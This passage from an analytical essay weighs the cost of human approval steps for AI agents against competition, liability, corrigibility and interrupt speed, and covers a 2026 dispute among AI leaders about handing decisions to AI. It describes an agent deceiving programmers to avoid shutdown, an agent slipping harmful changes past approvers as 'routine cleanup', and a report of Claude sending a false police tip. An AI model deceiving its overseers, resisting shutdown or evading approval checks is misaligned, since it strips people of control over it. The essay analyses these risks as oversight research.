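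Rival armies have even less to hold them back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in February 2026 that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). But a government that can't tell whether its adversary has deployed them might act on suspicion. In that case, the pressure to deploy them exists even if both sides still have people approving every strike.

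### Delays that nobody can skip

Suppose each check-in interval also contains x hours of delay that both sides have to sit through, such as an experiment, a test run or a delivery. The supervised agent then takes m/r + x + w hours per interval and its rival takes m/r + x. The waiting cost ratio becomes

(m/r + x + w)/(m/r + x) = 1 + w/(m/r + x)

As r grows, m/r shrinks toward zero and the ratio tends to 1 + w/x instead of infinity. The table uses two hours of work per interval and 15-minute waits, as in the 40-hour example:

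| Shared delay per interval, x | Ratio at r = 10 | Ratio at r = 100 | Ratio at r = 1,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 13.5 | 126 | None |
| 1 minute | 2.2 | 7.8 | 14.4 | 16 |
| 30 minutes | 1.36 | 1.48 | 1.50 | 1.5 |
| 24 hours | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

With half an hour of shared delay, the supervised agent never takes more than one and a half times as long as its rival. At r = 100, the 40-hour job now takes 15.4 hours with approvals and 10.4 without. The rival still finishes five hours earlier, which could decide a patent race. In ordinary business, where one job follows another, a rival that completes one and a half times as many jobs is easier to compete with than one that completes 13 times as many.

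Approvals may even add no time if the person can decide during the shared delay. A developer can read a code change while a 30-minute test suite runs, so an answer within 15 minutes doesn't slow the agent. This doesn't work when the decision has to come before the delay starts, as with a shipment or a trial on patients.

The size of x depends mostly on how much of the work happens outside a computer. Liang lists delays that no agent can shortcut, including laboratory experiments, clinical trials, hardware deployment, shipping, user interviews and regulatory approval. A one-week approval before a three-year clinical trial adds about 0.6% to the total time. Liang correctly treats such delays as a bottleneck on top of human judgment, but they also reduce the share of total time that human judgment takes.

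In software, by contrast, Liang observes that the work is mostly deciding what to do, and an agent carries out its decisions almost at once. The shared delay is also small in data analysis, drafting, electronic trading, mathematics that a computer can check, and much of the work of finding and exploiting security flaws. AI research falls in between, because a small experiment may take minutes and a large training run takes weeks.

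The shared delay can shrink too. If better simulations halve it from 30 minutes to 15, the limit on the ratio rises from 1.5 to 2. A firm that buys more test machines than its rival may also cut its own delay, x, without cutting anyone else's.

### What competition rewards

A trading firm or a team defending a network against an attack may lose everything by being slow, but a lot of other work is less urgent. If a customer orders the 40-hour job on Monday morning and plans to read the result on Tuesday, finishing in 5.4 hours is as good as finishing in 24 minutes.

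However, approvals can lose a firm business even when nobody is in a hurry, because the approver's labour costs money. The 20 three-minute decisions in the 40-hour job add up to an hour, or $50 at the wage used earlier. If running the agent costs $20 (an invented figure), the job costs $70 with approvals and $20 without. The $50 difference is trivial compared with the $2,000 it would cost to have a person do the work, but it is large once firms compete mainly with each other and prices fall toward cost. Neither shared delays nor faster responses would change it. The premise about elapsed time is therefore too narrow, and including labour costs makes the argument stronger.

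Avoiding costly failures can justify keeping an approval step even though it slows work. The risky action described earlier has a 1% chance of causing $100,000 in damage. If the approver catches 63% of harmful actions, the approval prevents about $630 of expected damage, while at r = 10 a 15-minute wait costs $125 in idle agent time. By the rule for when a gate pays, a firm that bears all of the damage should keep the gate, and a rival that drops it loses money on average. But if the firm bears only a tenth of the damage and strangers bear the rest, the gate saves the firm only $63, which is less than the wait costs, so dropping it is profitable.

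Liability law affects which of these firms is typical. In this example, the firm keeps the gate if it must pay for at least a fifth of the damage. At r = 100 the wait costs $1,250, assuming the agent sits idle and its output keeps its value, so even a firm liable for all the damage would drop the gate unless the wait fell to about seven and a half minutes. Liability also does little to deter a small company that would go bankrupt long before it paid for a large disaster.

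Customers' trust has a similar effect without a court. A supplier whose agent deletes a client's records can lose that client and others. But this protects approvals only if customers know which suppliers really check their agents' work, and an approval given without reading the work looks much the same to them as a careful one.

The best-known argument that these counterweights will fail comes from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that natural selection needs only variation, some resemblance between generations, and different rates of spread. AI systems meet all three conditions. Companies copy and adapt the systems that serve them best, so systems that work with less human involvement should spread if competition favours them.

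Hendrycks illustrates this with a hypothetical story. At first, people check an AI's output carefully. After months or years in which nothing needs correcting, companies remove the oversight to be more efficient. They then give the AI vaguer goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to do this lose out to their competitors.

That step from "nothing needed correcting" to "no need to check" is believable, but it's a mistake if the checks were poor. If approvers catch 13.6% of harmful actions, as the testers in Anthropic's trial did, and catches are independent, they have a 23% chance of missing all of the first ten. A company could let ten harmful actions through, see no corrections on record and switch the checks off.

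His historical evidence is less convincing. Hendrycks points out that IBM's chess program Deep Blue followed rules that people could inspect, while the deep learning systems that replaced such programs are far more capable and much harder to understand. He concedes that safety has some economic value but says that the desire for performance has outweighed it. That history concerns how developers build models, so it doesn't show that companies with human approvals lose to companies without them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also describes strong pressures to reduce human oversight, but it draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper and so adds little independent support.

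People also do much of the selecting. Buyers, insurers and regulators can favour systems with good oversight, and Hendrycks accepts that enough coordination could stop the competitive struggle. But people may not keep this influence indefinitely. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that as AI replaces human labour and thinking, it can weaken the means by which people influence economies and states. People would need those means, which include voting and consumer choice, to keep approvals competitive.

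### Correctable without asking first

AI safety researchers call a system "corrigible" if it cooperates when people try to correct it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out four minimum requirements. The system must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least tell the programmers about them. It must preserve their ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or creates other systems.

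That list doesn't require the system to ask before it acts. Soares and colleagues make this explicit in their model of an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down if someone presses the button, but should neither prevent nor cause the press. Any agents it builds should also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its normal goal. Until someone presses the button, the agent can work at full speed, with a waiting cost ratio of 1.

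Requiring approval doesn't guarantee that an agent is corrigible. An agent that stops before every deployment can still get a harmful change through most approval steps by describing it as routine cleanup. Such an agent isn't corrigible, because it deceives the people who approve its work. Approvers usually have to rely on what the agent reports, so approval works much better if the agent is already corrigible.

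It is hard to give a capable agent the right incentives about shutdown. Suppose an agent scores 10 points for achieving its normal goal and 2 for shutting down on request, and there is a 50% chance that someone presses the shutdown button. Its expected score is 6. If it can mislead its programmers at the expense of one point of its normal score, and this cuts the chance of a press to 10%, its expected score rises to 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3. If shutting down scored 20 points, the agent would instead gain by provoking a press. If both outcomes scored 10, it would gain nothing by interfering.

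Soares and colleagues use this balancing in their simple model, but none of the methods they tried, including this one, met all their requirements. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reports little progress since then on defining goals that are both useful and corrigible.

Developers still aim for something like human control. Anthropic wants its Claude models to be "broadly safe", which means not undermining appropriate human mechanisms for overseeing AI. That aim doesn't depend on approval prompts, and Anthropic kept it when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. In the February study, Anthropic argued that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, without approving every action.

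A stronger version of the premise is that a cautious developer may want approvals as a backstop, because nobody can yet prove that training has made a model corrigible. The software that enforces a permission rule runs outside the model, so it can block a command whether or not the model cooperates. This seems a good reason to keep some approvals today, but it gets weaker as agents become more capable, because a system with an incentive to resist its creators may find a way around their restrictions. Soares and colleagues therefore wanted a system that never has that incentive.

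### Stopping a fast agent in time

Even a perfectly corrigible agent can do a lot of damage before anyone tells it to stop. Suppose a person needs 30 seconds to notice a problem and interrupt. The table shows how much the agent does in that time, assuming 40 tool calls per hour of work, as before, and the February study's finding that 0.8% of calls look irreversible:

| Agent speed, r | Work done in 30 seconds | Tool calls | Irreversible actions, on average |
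|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 minutes | 3 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 50 minutes | 33 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 8.3 hours | 333 | 2.7 |

At r = 10, a person who takes thirty seconds to interrupt the agent usually does so before anything permanent has happened. At r = 1,000, the agent has done a full day's work by then, including two or three things that nobody can undo. Thirty seconds is also optimistic, since it assumes that someone is watching. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip that Claude had sent to the Philadelphia police, which was too late to interrupt the work.

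Being able to interrupt an agent is therefore much less useful when the agent works fast, unless its actions are reversible or delayed. If each email waits ten minutes in an outbox while the agent does other work, the hold may delay a job with 20 emails by only ten minutes. If the agent instead had to stop and wait 15 minutes for approval of each email, the approvals would take five hours.

But unlike a blocked action, a held one goes ahead if nobody objects. If a reviewer would catch 63% of harmful emails but reaches only half of them during a ten-minute hold, the catch rate falls to about 32%. And if the next step depends on the action, as when a supplier won't ship until a payment arrives, the agent still has to wait for the hold to end.

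Some irreversible actions can't be delayed without delaying the rest of the work, so they still need approval first. With one such action per ten hours of work and 12 minutes for each approval, the work takes 1.2 times as long as it would without approvals at r = 10, 3 times as long at r = 100 and 21 times as long at r = 1,000. That is a real handicap for very fast agents, but far fewer actions need approval than under a rule of approving everything, and many of them could do enough damage to justify the wait.

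### The November 2026 dispute

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about how much power to hand to AI. On 25 November, Mills reported in Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that once an AI is demonstrably better than any person at a task such as preventing disasters, it is irrational or even unethical not to let it decide. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should use if they are statistically safer.

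This argument is about the quality of decisions. It would apply even to an AI that worked no faster than a person, so it doesn't depend on how much time is lost waiting.

Executives at other companies objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people shouldn't accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro's Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had already criticised what he calls the industry's "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force in society. In a lecture covered by The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said the consensus comes from a shared intuition that this is inevitable,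 whether or not people in the industry think it good. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay based on the lecture, Ball presents these views as his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

The belief that firms will inevitably drop human control is closer to the competition argument. It could be partly self-fulfilling, since a firm that is sure its rivals will drop human control has less reason to keep its own, but it isn't evidence that approvals make firms uncompetitive.

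Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender free will, and said that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. Axios stood by its report. According to Mills (2026), *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Amodei opposes letting AI govern, but thinks that letting it complete a task end to end, such as designing a cancer drug or writing software, is clearly desirable in many cases. Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

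These statements show what the leaders of competing companies are willing to defend in public. All of the companies sell AI that does more and more work by itself, and Castro suggests the leaders may disagree less in practice than their language implies. According to Mills, some AI leaders privately worry that talk of handing over decisions is feeding a public backlash. That worry gives companies a commercial reason to promise human control, though promising it is easier than requiring approval steps. None of the leaders quoted gives a figure for what approvals cost or how much business firms lose by keeping them.

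Amodei's distinction fits the difference between approval and corrigibility. A company can let an agent write software without stopping for approval, while people still decide what it should build and keep the power to shut it down. But he also warned that if AI systems build their successors with too little supervision, their capabilities could advance faster than people can control or adapt to them.

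The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within five to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science because the systems that run them will be too complicated. They might still have the legal right to stop an AI system but be unable to tell when they should.
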